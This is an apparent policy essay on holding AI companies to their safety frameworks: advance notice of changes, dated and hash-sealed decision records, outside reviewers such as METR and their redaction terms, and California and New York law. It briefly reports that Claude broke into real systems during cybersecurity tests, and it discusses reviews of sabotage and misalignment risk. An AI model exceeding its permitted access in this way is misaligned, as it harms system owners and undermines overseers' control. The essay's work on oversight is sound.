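Requiring advance notice is the least burdensome limit on policy changes. If Anthropic had owed 30 days' notice of any change that weakened a commitment, the narrower security standard of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 13 June, three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4. The company would have had to meet the old standard, delay the release or openly make an exception. The notice period would have made no difference to the promise dropped in March, because that change had already been public for more than a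 month by the release. Changes that only add protection should take effect immediately. A company and its critics will sometimes disagree about whether a change weakens a commitment, so any change that adds some protections and removes others should wait the 30 days.

Publishing the old and new text side by side works well for small edits but is nearly useless for a complete rewrite, where everything is marked as new. For a rewrite, a company should list each promise in the old version and state whether it kept, changed or dropped it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) does something similar for the company's public goals. An equivalent page for version 3.0 would have put the pause promise near the top.

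The closest equivalent to the Halliburton rule is a ban on changing a threshold or standard while the company is assessing a model against it. A large AI company nearly always has some model in testing, so applying this ban literally might freeze the policy forever. Instead, the company should be able to change the policy whenever it likes, but each model should stay under the terms in force when its training began. Fixing the terms at the start of training is better than waiting until formal tests begin, because by then the staff may already have a good idea of the results.

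Exceptions based on competitors need an expiry date as well. A rival may fix its safeguards a month after a company has lowered its own, and the company will have little reason to check. If the exception ends automatically, the company has to produce new evidence to keep it.

Northfold could combine these limits:

> We may change this policy at any time. A change that weakens a commitment takes effect 30 days after we publish the old wording, the new wording and our reasons. It does not apply to any model whose training had begun by the day of publication. If we relax a safeguard because of a competitor, we will publicly name the safeguard and show our evidence to an outside reviewer. We will restore the safeguard after 90 days unless our board approves a new finding.

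The evidence goes to a reviewer because attackers could learn from a published version which company's model has no protection. The rule about training could also leave Northfold stuck with a requirement that turns out to be pointless, such as an outdated test. It would have to run the test anyway, or break its own policy and explain why. Running a test takes a few days, but if the requirement is a security standard that takes a year to build, Northfold could have to give up the release. A company that foresaw this might reject the clause or promise a weaker standard from the start.

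## Written reasons and records

Northfold's policy now requires the company to publish its reasons when it weakens a commitment. The policy could also require the company to record its reasons for every important decision on the day it makes the decision. Each record would take an officer an hour or two. By comparison, METR spent eleven weeks reviewing one of Anthropic's reports, and lawyers can spend years reconstructing what a manager thought at the time of a decision.

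Written reasons are good evidence because the decider can't improve them later. American courts judge a federal agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made it. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganisation. The commission's order relied on what it took to be settled legal rules about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those rules did not forbid the purchases. The commission's lawyers had a better argument, based on its experience with reorganisations, but the Court refused to uphold the order on that ground because the commission hadn't relied on it at the time. The commission then reconsidered, reached the same result for the new reason, and won in 1947. A duty to give reasons may not change a decision, but it forces the decider to choose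 reasons that other people can test.

Dated reasons also let readers see changes. In May 2026, when METR expected Anthropic to revise part of the February Risk Report, it published both its original review and an updated one, listed the differences, and recommended the original, which judged the report as METR had first received it. A company could do the same with its safety findings. If an officer rejects one model because the testers gave it only one attempt at each question, then approves another after the same kind of test, a reader with both records can ask what changed.

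### What to write down

A useful record covers the question, the evidence, any dissent, the alternatives, who decided and when. Suppose Northfold's Safety Officer had read the evaluator's memo before releasing the model. The record might be:

> **Decision 14, 3 March.** We tested whether this model can give a beginner serious help in making a biological weapon. It scored 11%, and our limit is 20%. One evaluator objects that the model had only one attempt at each question. We gave it ten attempts at 40 of the questions, and its score on them rose from 11% to 14%. We considered waiting a week to repeat the whole test, but decided the partial result was far enough below the limit. We will withdraw the model if it scores above 20% on the full repeat, due on 10 March. The Safety Officer made this decision.

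The evaluator can say whether this summary of the objection is fair, and a reviewer can repeat the 40 questions. Anyone who knows that a rival launched its model on 4 March can ask why Northfold could not wait a week. The most useful line is the promise to withdraw the model, because in it the officer names a result that would prove the decision wrong.

The record doesn't prove that these were the officer's real reasons, because someone who had already decided to release the model could have written the same paragraph. Northfold can make it harder to justify a decision already made by recording, before the tests start, which results would block the release.

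### Sealing a record until later

Some records describe weaknesses that attackers could use, so a company may need to keep them private for months. It can still prove afterwards that it has not altered them. A hash function is standard software that turns any document into a short fingerprint, typically 64 characters long. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can practically work backwards from the fingerprint to the text. Northfold publishes the fingerprint on the day of the decision. When it publishes the record a year later, anyone can run the same software and check that the fingerprints match. Northfold should add a long random number to the record before computing the fingerprint, because otherwise an outsider could guess the likely wordings of a short record and test each one.

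The policy has to close several gaps in sealing. Northfold could seal two versions of a record, one cautious and one confident, then open whichever looks better, so it should number its decisions and publish exactly one fingerprint for each. It could also refuse to open a record, so an outside law firm should hold a copy and a release date. If Northfold blacks out a paragraph when it opens the record, the fingerprint will no longer match, so it should seal each paragraph separately.

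### What happened when British companies had to explain themselves

For decades, large British companies have had to give public reasons for their discretionary choices. The UK Corporate Governance Code describes how a board should work, for example that the chair and chief executive should be different people. A listed company can depart from a provision if it explains why in its annual report. Lawyers call this "comply or explain". Shareholders, not a court, judge whether the explanation is good enough.

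*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) covers 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. More companies complied with the code each year, but those that departed from it often gave standard explanations. In a 2005 version of the study, Arcot and colleagues checked 1,286 annual reports against eight provisions and found 1,576 departures. Companies gave no explanation for 17% of these. For most provisions, roughly six departures in ten came with a general reason that could have applied to almost any company, and only about two in ten came with a specific one.

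An explanation counted as specific only if it included a verifiable fact about the company's own circumstances. In 1998 the company BBA said it had not named a senior independent director because three new non-executive directors had joined within a year and the board needed time to settle. In 1999 Reuters said it considered the same appointment "unnecessary at present". Shareholders could check BBA's appointments and ask again the next year, but Reuters gave them nothing to check. The researchers did not assess whether specific reasons made business sense, so even two in ten is a generous count of good explanations.

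Specific reasons were informative. Companies that complied or gave specific reasons for not complying returned over 12% a year more to investors than those that gave general reasons or none, after adjusting for size and valuation. This is probably because well-run companies could explain what they were doing, rather than because the explanations themselves raised returns. But most shareholders seem not to have noticed the difference. The supermarket chain Morrison, for example, departed from six of the eight provisions with little or no explanation, and its shareholders apparently did not object until its profits fell in 2004.

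Explanations can get longer without getting more specific. Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, examined 646 explanations by large British companies from 2004/5 and 2011/12. The average length grew from 74 words to 87, but the share of companies without a specific explanation rose from 55% to 60%. They also measured use of the passive voice, because a sentence such as "The Code has not been complied with" conceals who made the decision. No auditor raised a problem with any company's compliance, but auditors only had to check whether companies disclosed departures from nine provisions, not the quality of the explanations.

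The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the code, has complained about this for years. Its *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) described some explanations as little more than "an assertion of difference". The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) found that 39 of 100 companies departed from at least one provision, compared with 25 in the FRC's 2025 review. The 2026 review was the first under a new version of the code, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. The best explanations covered why the alternative suited the company, what risks it created, what the company was doing about them and whether the arrangement was temporary, but the quality was still inconsistent. Companies also often reported what their boards had discussed or decided without explaining what had changed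 as a result.

An AI company that writes "We consider our safeguards adequate" is giving the same kind of explanation as Reuters did. To match BBA's, the company would have to make a claim about this particular model that could turn out to be false and that would have been different for a different model.

### Promises that left no public evidence

The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 mostly did not require the companies to publish anything about how they carried them out. The eight commitments covered subjects such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024,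 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. A zero does not show that a company broke its promise, only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that it had kept it. Some promises left almost none:

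| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 | Why outsiders struggle to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | Details could help a thief |
| Share safety information with governments | 2 | The information is private |
| Test for every listed type of risk | 2 | Companies do not publish everything they test |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 | Budgets and authority are internal, and "empower" has no measure |
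| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 | The promise does not define what counts |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but all 16 published their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway. A high score could also mean little, since several of the 14 companies that got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio made no models that produced either.

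The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the combinations, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to ambiguous wording. If careful researchers with the same documents can disagree about whether a company kept its promise, an ordinary reader is unlikely to be able to tell. The companies' own accounts sometimes left out necessary details. Salesforce, for example, cited its rewards for outsiders who report security flaws but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

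Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what steps they took to meet it and which of those steps they would not have taken otherwise. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matched its actions to its commitments. The page, last updated in July, now groups the information by topic (Anthropic, 2026). Such a page is a good index, but its reliability depends on the company knowing what its own systems are doing.

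### Eleven months without a filter

In May 2025 Anthropic began using screening classifiers to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had not known about this gap. About 50,000 people had access, mostly through outside vendors. Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

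The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off logging as well as blocking, so the traffic never reached any of Anthropic's review systems. A record of who had approved the exemption, for which users and until when would have given somebody a reason to look again. Without one, Anthropic could find the problem only by going back to the raw transcripts, which it was fortunate still to have.

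Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had typed. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. That is reassuring, although an automated search can miss things. Anthropic also said that finding the gap made it think it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

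The disclosure came in the second of the Risk Reports that Anthropic's policy requires. In the first, published in February while the filters were still off, Anthropic rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons of known types as "very low" without considering the contractor platforms. In August it changed the February rating to "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) called this a "quiet retroactive downgrade", which is fair, since the correction was inside a 186-page document.

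The duty to report did not expose the gap, and for a while it gave readers false reassurance. But the February report recorded what Anthropic had claimed and on what basis, which made the correction possible. Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because Anthropic revealed a lot that it "did not have to disclose". That is to Anthropic's credit, but it also means that a less candid company could have met the same duty without disclosing the gap.

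The public learned of the problem about fifteen months after it began and four months after it ended. Regular reports are too slow for failures like this. If the company had been required to disclose any lapse in a promised safeguard within 30 days of discovering it, the public would probably have learned of this one by the end of May.

### Boilerplate, legal caution and secrets

The British evidence suggests that many companies forced to give reasons will produce boilerplate. In its March 2026 guidance, the FRC attributes this to a culture that treats departures from its governance code with suspicion, so that companies claim full compliance even when another arrangement would suit them better. AI companies will do the same if critics treat every recorded doubt as a scandal. Shrives and Brennan could treat an explanation's length as a sign of effort, but a language model can now write twenty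 pages of plausible reasons in a minute. Readers should look instead for facts and predictions that might prove wrong, and compare the reasons given for different decisions, because reasons that would fit any of five model releases equally well are probably not the real ones.

Legal caution can make a company's written records show more confidence than its staff had. An opponent in a lawsuit can ask a court for internal records, and sealing them doesn't help, because the court can order the company to open them. Lawyers may therefore tell staff to raise doubts by phone, or to address them to a lawyer so that the company can claim they are confidential legal advice.

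Careful lawyers also have a reason to want honest records, since a court that examines process, as in *Braganza*, will favour an officer who considered an objection and answered it. A company can encourage honest records by letting objectors write their own entries and by publishing the number of objections to each release. Thirty releases with no objections would suggest that staff either weren't looking for problems or were afraid to record them. Dissent can also come out in other ways. Anthropic gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages and documents, asked it to review the draft August report, and published the result. According to The Next Web, the review disclosed that a decision to raise a different risk rating "was genuinely contested inside the company". Readers would have learned more if the people who disagreed had given their own accounts.

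Secrecy is sometimes necessary, but companies can usually reveal more than they do. In the White House study, at least one company had published something on each indicator for protecting model weights, so the others could probably have done so safely. Raw logs are more sensitive. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a US congressman, asked Anthropic for its logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. He complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not released them (Casar, 2026). If a company's framework states in advance who may see the full record and when, the company can avoid deciding each such request under pressure.

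Those readers need not include the public. METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research with access to material that Anthropic had not published. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the section did not adequately support Anthropic's finding of very low risk.

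## Outside reviewers and the limits companies set on them

An external reviewer is a body outside the company that reads non-public evidence and publishes a judgement on it. Shareholders rely on auditors in much the same way. Few ever see a company's invoices, but they can read the signed opinion of an accountant who has. A reviewer can stand in for the public if it knows roughly what an informed outsider would want to know and is free to publish what it thinks.

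A company can weaken an outside review by choosing a friendly reviewer, showing it too little information, asking it a narrow question, editing what it publishes, or ignoring its findings. State laws are starting to require audits, but so far METR has mostly reviewed AI companies on terms the companies agreed to, which gives the companies influence at each of these points.

### Boardwalk v. Bandera

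Loews, an American conglomerate, controlled the general partner that ran Boardwalk, a gas pipeline partnership, and owned just over half of its units, which are similar to shares. The partnership agreement let the general partner buy out the other investors at the average market price of the previous 180 trading days. Before doing so, it needed a written opinion from lawyers that Boardwalk's tax status had harmed, or was reasonably likely to harm, the maximum rates its pipelines could charge. The general partner could use its regular lawyers, and the opinion had to be acceptable to it.

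In March 2018 the federal energy regulator announced that pipeline partnerships could no longer include an income tax allowance in their rates. Boardwalk's price fell, which made a buyout cheaper. The law firm Baker Botts wrote the opinion, although much about the effect on actual rates was still undecided. A second firm, Skadden, advised that it would be reasonable to accept the opinion. In July the general partner bought the units for about $1.5 billion, and investors including the fund Bandera sued.

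Vice Chancellor Laster, who had also decided *Akorn*, ruled for the investors in November 2021 and awarded them about $690 million. He found that the lawyers had contrived their opinion by knowingly making unrealistic assumptions and reasoning towards the result their client wanted. He concluded that the general partner had therefore never met the condition for a buyout.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed his decision in *Boardwalk v. Bandera* (December 2022) because of two other clauses. One protected the general partner from paying damages unless it had acted in bad faith or with similarly serious fault. The other required courts to presume conclusively that the general partner acted in good faith when it relied on an adviser's advice in matters it reasonably believed to be within the adviser's expertise. The general partner had relied on Skadden, so the clauses protected it, and the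 court did not need to decide whether Baker Botts had written its opinion honestly. When the case returned to Laster, he ruled against the investors on their remaining claims in September 2024.

The investors' main protection was that a lawyer might refuse to sign. But the general partner's side picked the lawyers, and it asked the second firm only whether accepting the first firm's opinion was reasonable. Once the general partner had that advice, it did not owe damages even if the opinion was contrived. A safety framework has no such damages clause, but a company that can point to an independent review is similarly protected in public debate. Its framework should therefore state that a favourable review does not reduce the company's responsibility for the decision.

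### Who chooses the reviewer

Anthropic selects its own reviewers. Its policy requires them to have experience testing for dangerous abilities and reasons to be candid, and it bars anyone with a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with someone who works there.

METR mostly fits that description. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict checked the member's work.

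A reviewer that takes no money from companies can still lose its access to them. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies let it in again. This risk gives even honest evaluators a reason to be tactful.

Companies also turn reviewers down. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A company may have good reasons to refuse a particular tester, but readers can't judge its choice of reviewer if they know only whom it accepted.

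In October Anthropic began giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their access, but the government appoints bank examiners, and banks can't choose or dismiss them. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

### What the reviewer sees and what it is asked

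METR's access to Anthropic has varied widely. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. In early 2026, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. But METR's review of 20 October 2026 used only Anthropic's internal Risk Report. A reviewer who has only the company's own argument can find gaps in its logic but is unlikely to discover facts the company left out.

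The autumn assessment went much deeper. METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

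Midway through the review, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. The decision is awkward for Anthropic, which has proposed that companies publish how they divide their computing power. Readers know about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it.

The question reviewers answer matters as much as the access they get. Anthropic's February Risk Report relied heavily on non-public evidence about automated research, including internal tests and a staff survey. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR explained that it had not considered whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out. Like Skadden, METR had answered a narrower question than an outsider might assume.

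Giving outside reviewers access can also help before they have read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. No internal auditor had prompted the discovery of the missed set, though one might have.

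### What the reviewer may publish

The October review had the strictest terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it. Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but did not change its conclusions.

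A company's power to veto reviews makes the published ones less informative, even if the company never uses it. Suppose a company commissions four reviews, blocks the critical one and lets the other three appear. Each of those three can carry a true statement that the company removed nothing from it. To see that a review is missing, readers would need to know how many the company had commissioned, and a reviewer whose work was blocked may not be free to tell them.

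In November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. METR exercised this right at the beginning of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing research.

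OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will each work inside the company on an agreed subject.

| Review | What the reviewer sees | What the company can do to the published text |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Approve which non-public evidence METR discloses |
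| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Redact it or veto it |
| METR on research acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information, which METR may disclose |
| METR's employee-like access at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Material within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

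The companies in the first row "had no editorial control", according to the METR thread reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The newer terms are better than a veto, though the words "narrow" and "confidential" leave the companies some discretion. OpenAI's right to request a delay also needs a time limit, because even an uncut critical review may be too late to influence the decision if it appears two months after a release.

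The number of redactions is a poor measure of a review's quality. The October review had no redactions, but METR called it relatively lightweight. Redactions removed much of the best evidence from the November assessment because METR had seen far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

### When Anthropic must get a review

Anthropic's policy describes a full external review, with better terms than METR had in October. The reviewer receives the whole Risk Report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and judges the redactions as well as the argument. The reviewer may publish concerns about Anthropic's conduct during the review, so a veto would conflict with the policy. However, the reviewer can't disclose confidential information, and the policy doesn't specify who settles disputes over what is confidential.

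But Anthropic has to complete such a review only if a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" and also covers a "highly capable" model.

The redaction condition is fairly demanding of the company. A report meets it if the redactions remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that readers could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with Anthropic. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make this finding alone. Employees who see the unredacted report can also object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

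But the condition covers only what Anthropic removes from a report, not what it left out from the start. METR noted that the section of the February report it reviewed contained no specific redactions to comment on, even though the section depended on evidence the public could not see. A company could stay under the threshold for redactions by putting less in its private report.

The "highly capable" condition is much looser. A model qualifies "if we conclude" that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The policy sets no deadline for that conclusion and does not require it to be reasonable. It also doesn't name here who decides, though the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on the risk assessment as a whole. An outsider's conclusion doesn't trigger the condition, so neither METR's November finding that a crossing was plausible nor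 the firmer conclusion in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) obliged Anthropic to get a review. Nothing public suggests that the policy required METR's autumn reviews, so Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing them.

Requiring both conditions also means that a report on the most dangerous model Anthropic has ever built needs no review if Anthropic publishes it almost whole. This makes some sense because outsiders could then check the report themselves, but they could not interview staff or ask for the data behind a chart.

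In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust two powers that partly make up for these weaknesses. The trust can request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, even if neither condition applies. Trustees who doubt the company's finding that no model is highly capable can therefore request a review without waiting for the company to revise it. The trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

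The trust can reject a reviewer, but the policy does not let it appoint one. A review it requests may be private, and the policy doesn't say who decides whether it is. The trustees also need enough information to know when to request a review, and although Anthropic must brief them regularly, it prepares the briefings itself. If the trust never requests a review, the public can't tell whether the trustees were satisfied or didn't look.

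The next Risk Report is due by February 2027, six months after the last. Because Anthropic's November declaration was not about a particular model, the report will need a full review only if its redactions are significant and Anthropic also concludes that a model in it is highly capable.

### The argument over redaction

Anthropic has a better case for secrecy than most companies. If it published the methods that speed up its research, competitors could use them, including any with weaker safeguards. Anyone who worries about an AI race should not want those methods made public. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, made this argument about the November redactions, while accepting that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

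Sharing secrets with a reviewer also gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key that let them run public models at its expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses. Such incidents are a good reason to have reviewers read the most sensitive material on the company's own computers, but a weaker reason to stop them from describing what they found.

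On 27 November Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report, or for the missing material in some other form, and for the basis of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, gave the same reason for every redaction, that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that redacting this information "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

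Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said a committee could read it in private. That would address most of the concern about competitors, unless Anthropic thinks the committee would leak the material. It would not fully solve the problem of verification. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the committee would need its own experts to interpret it.

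In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection to relying on a reviewer's word. An accountant's signature is informative partly because accountants share rules for checking accounts. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that AI safety has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't argue about how to interpret it, and the field can't develop the standards that would make an auditor's signature useful. This is a strong argument for publishing measurements and survey results, but a weaker one for publishing a training method that competitors could copy.

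When a company has to redact material, the reviewer should at least be able to say whether the missing material affects its conclusions, since this reveals no trade secrets. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. In November it said nearly the opposite. Readers can therefore rely on the published evidence in the *Frontier Risk Report*, but have to trust METR's judgement much more in the November case.

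Such a statement doesn't tell readers which way the hidden evidence points. In its May review of the February report, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's finding of very low risk if it had seen only the evidence in the original report, but it agreed after considering other evidence, including its own tests. A reviewer could address the problem by making the same comparison for redactions, stating what it would conclude from the public text alone and what it concludes from everything it has seen. If the two conclusions differ, readers will know that the redactions matter and in which direction.

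### What follows from a finding

Anthropic sometimes changes its reports after a review. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public version to eventually resemble the later one. The May review also found that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no".

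Outside reviewers can get a report corrected more easily than they can change a decision. Opus 4.6 was already on sale when METR found the evidence about automated research inadequate. Even under the full review procedure, the reviewer gets the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and up to a week after the board and the trust receive it. The reviewer then has 30 days to comment. The policy does not require Anthropic to reply, or to delay anything if the reviewer disagrees.

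A company could give the reviewer a veto over releases, but it would then have a much stronger reason to choose someone agreeable. Requiring it to answer criticism before a release costs less and still leaves a record. Northfold could put that duty in its agreement with the reviewer:

> Northfold's independent directors choose the reviewer. At least 30 days before release, Northfold will give the reviewer its full safety report and the evidence behind it. The reviewer may examine any question that is relevant to the risk. Northfold may redact confidential details from the review, but may not veto or delay it. The reviewer may always publish its conclusions, list the requests Northfold refused, and state what it would have concluded from the public evidence alone. Northfold will publish an answer to each criticism before release. A favourable review does not reduce Northfold's responsibility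 for its decision.

This agreement would normally be a contract, unlike a safety framework. The reviewer promises work and confidentiality, and Northfold promises access and freedom to publish. If Northfold tried to suppress the review, the reviewer could go to court. Northfold should publish the agreement too, because otherwise readers would learn about a veto only if the reviewer was allowed to mention it.

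The 30 days would be a heavy burden for a company that releases a model every few weeks, so Northfold might limit the agreement to models more capable than any it has already had reviewed. Northfold could let the reviewer decide which models qualify. The reviewer would need the test results for every new model but could clear most of them in a day.

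## Who can act when a commitment is broken

If Northfold publishes a critical review, then ignores it and releases the model, the reviewer can only complain. But others may be able to sue the company over what it told the public.

| Route | Who can act | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Attorney General | The company broke its own framework, or made a misleading statement about it |
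| Federal consumer law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The company was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them |
| California's unfair competition law | Public prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive |
| Securities law: offering documents | People who bought shares issued under the document | It contained a material false statement or misleading omission |
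| Securities law: other statements | Investors who traded, and the Securities and Exchange Commission | The company deceived investors knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show a loss |
| Contract | The other party, and sometimes a person the contract was meant to benefit | A binding promise and a breach |

Most of these routes deal with deception, so they would pose little risk to a company that released a dangerous model after promising nothing about it.

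### State laws on safety frameworks

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to making a framework binding. Its central section, reprinted in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, mitigations, outside testing and the internal use of models, but the company decides what that approach is. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill a "very light-touch approach".

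Under California's SB 53, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The framework duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of the smallest covered company's revenue. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so releasing a model without a promised safeguard might count only once, however many people use the model.

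To prove a breach, the Attorney General must first show what the framework required. If a duty applies only to a model that "we determine" is dangerous, the Attorney General must show that the company made that determination, and SB 53 does not require the company to make one.

The ban on misleading statements partly fills that gap. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or its compliance with its framework. An officer who privately thought a model was dangerous could not legally announce that it was safe, even if the framework left the decision entirely to the officer. The ban applies wherever the company makes the statement, so a false statement about catastrophic risk in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy would be illegal even though Anthropic keeps that policy separate from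 the framework it published under the law.

The duty to comply might also cover the voluntary policies. The law defines a framework by its content rather than its title, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's policy fits that description reasonably well. The company would answer that the duty covers only the document it published to satisfy the law, and the definition doesn't settle the question.

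The ban has an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both a subjective standard (honesty) and an objective one (reasonableness). The exception covers only statements. Suppose Northfold misreads an unclear clause in its framework, skips a safeguard and announces that it has complied. If the misreading was sincere and reasonable, the announcement is lawful, but Northfold has still broken its framework and can owe a penalty for that.

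Under SB 53, companies can change their frameworks whenever they like, but after a material change they must publish the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". Northfold's own policy gives 30 days' notice before a weaker rule takes effect. Under SB 53 alone, a company could drop a safeguard, release the model the next day and publish its reasons weeks later. The Attorney General might argue that the old text binds the company until the new one is published, but the law does not specify this.

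SB 53 handles evidence better. A company that redacts a document it has to publish must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a violation to the Attorney General, the only official who can act on it, so the Attorney General may see emails that no outsider could obtain. If the company retaliates, these employees can sue. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

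New York's RAISE Act follows the same plan. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, private citizens cannot sue. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, a phrase that California's law lacks. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

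The New York act requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has. The second condition stops a company from delaying its report by never determining that an incident occurred. Anthropic could add the same reasonable-belief condition to its threshold for automated research.

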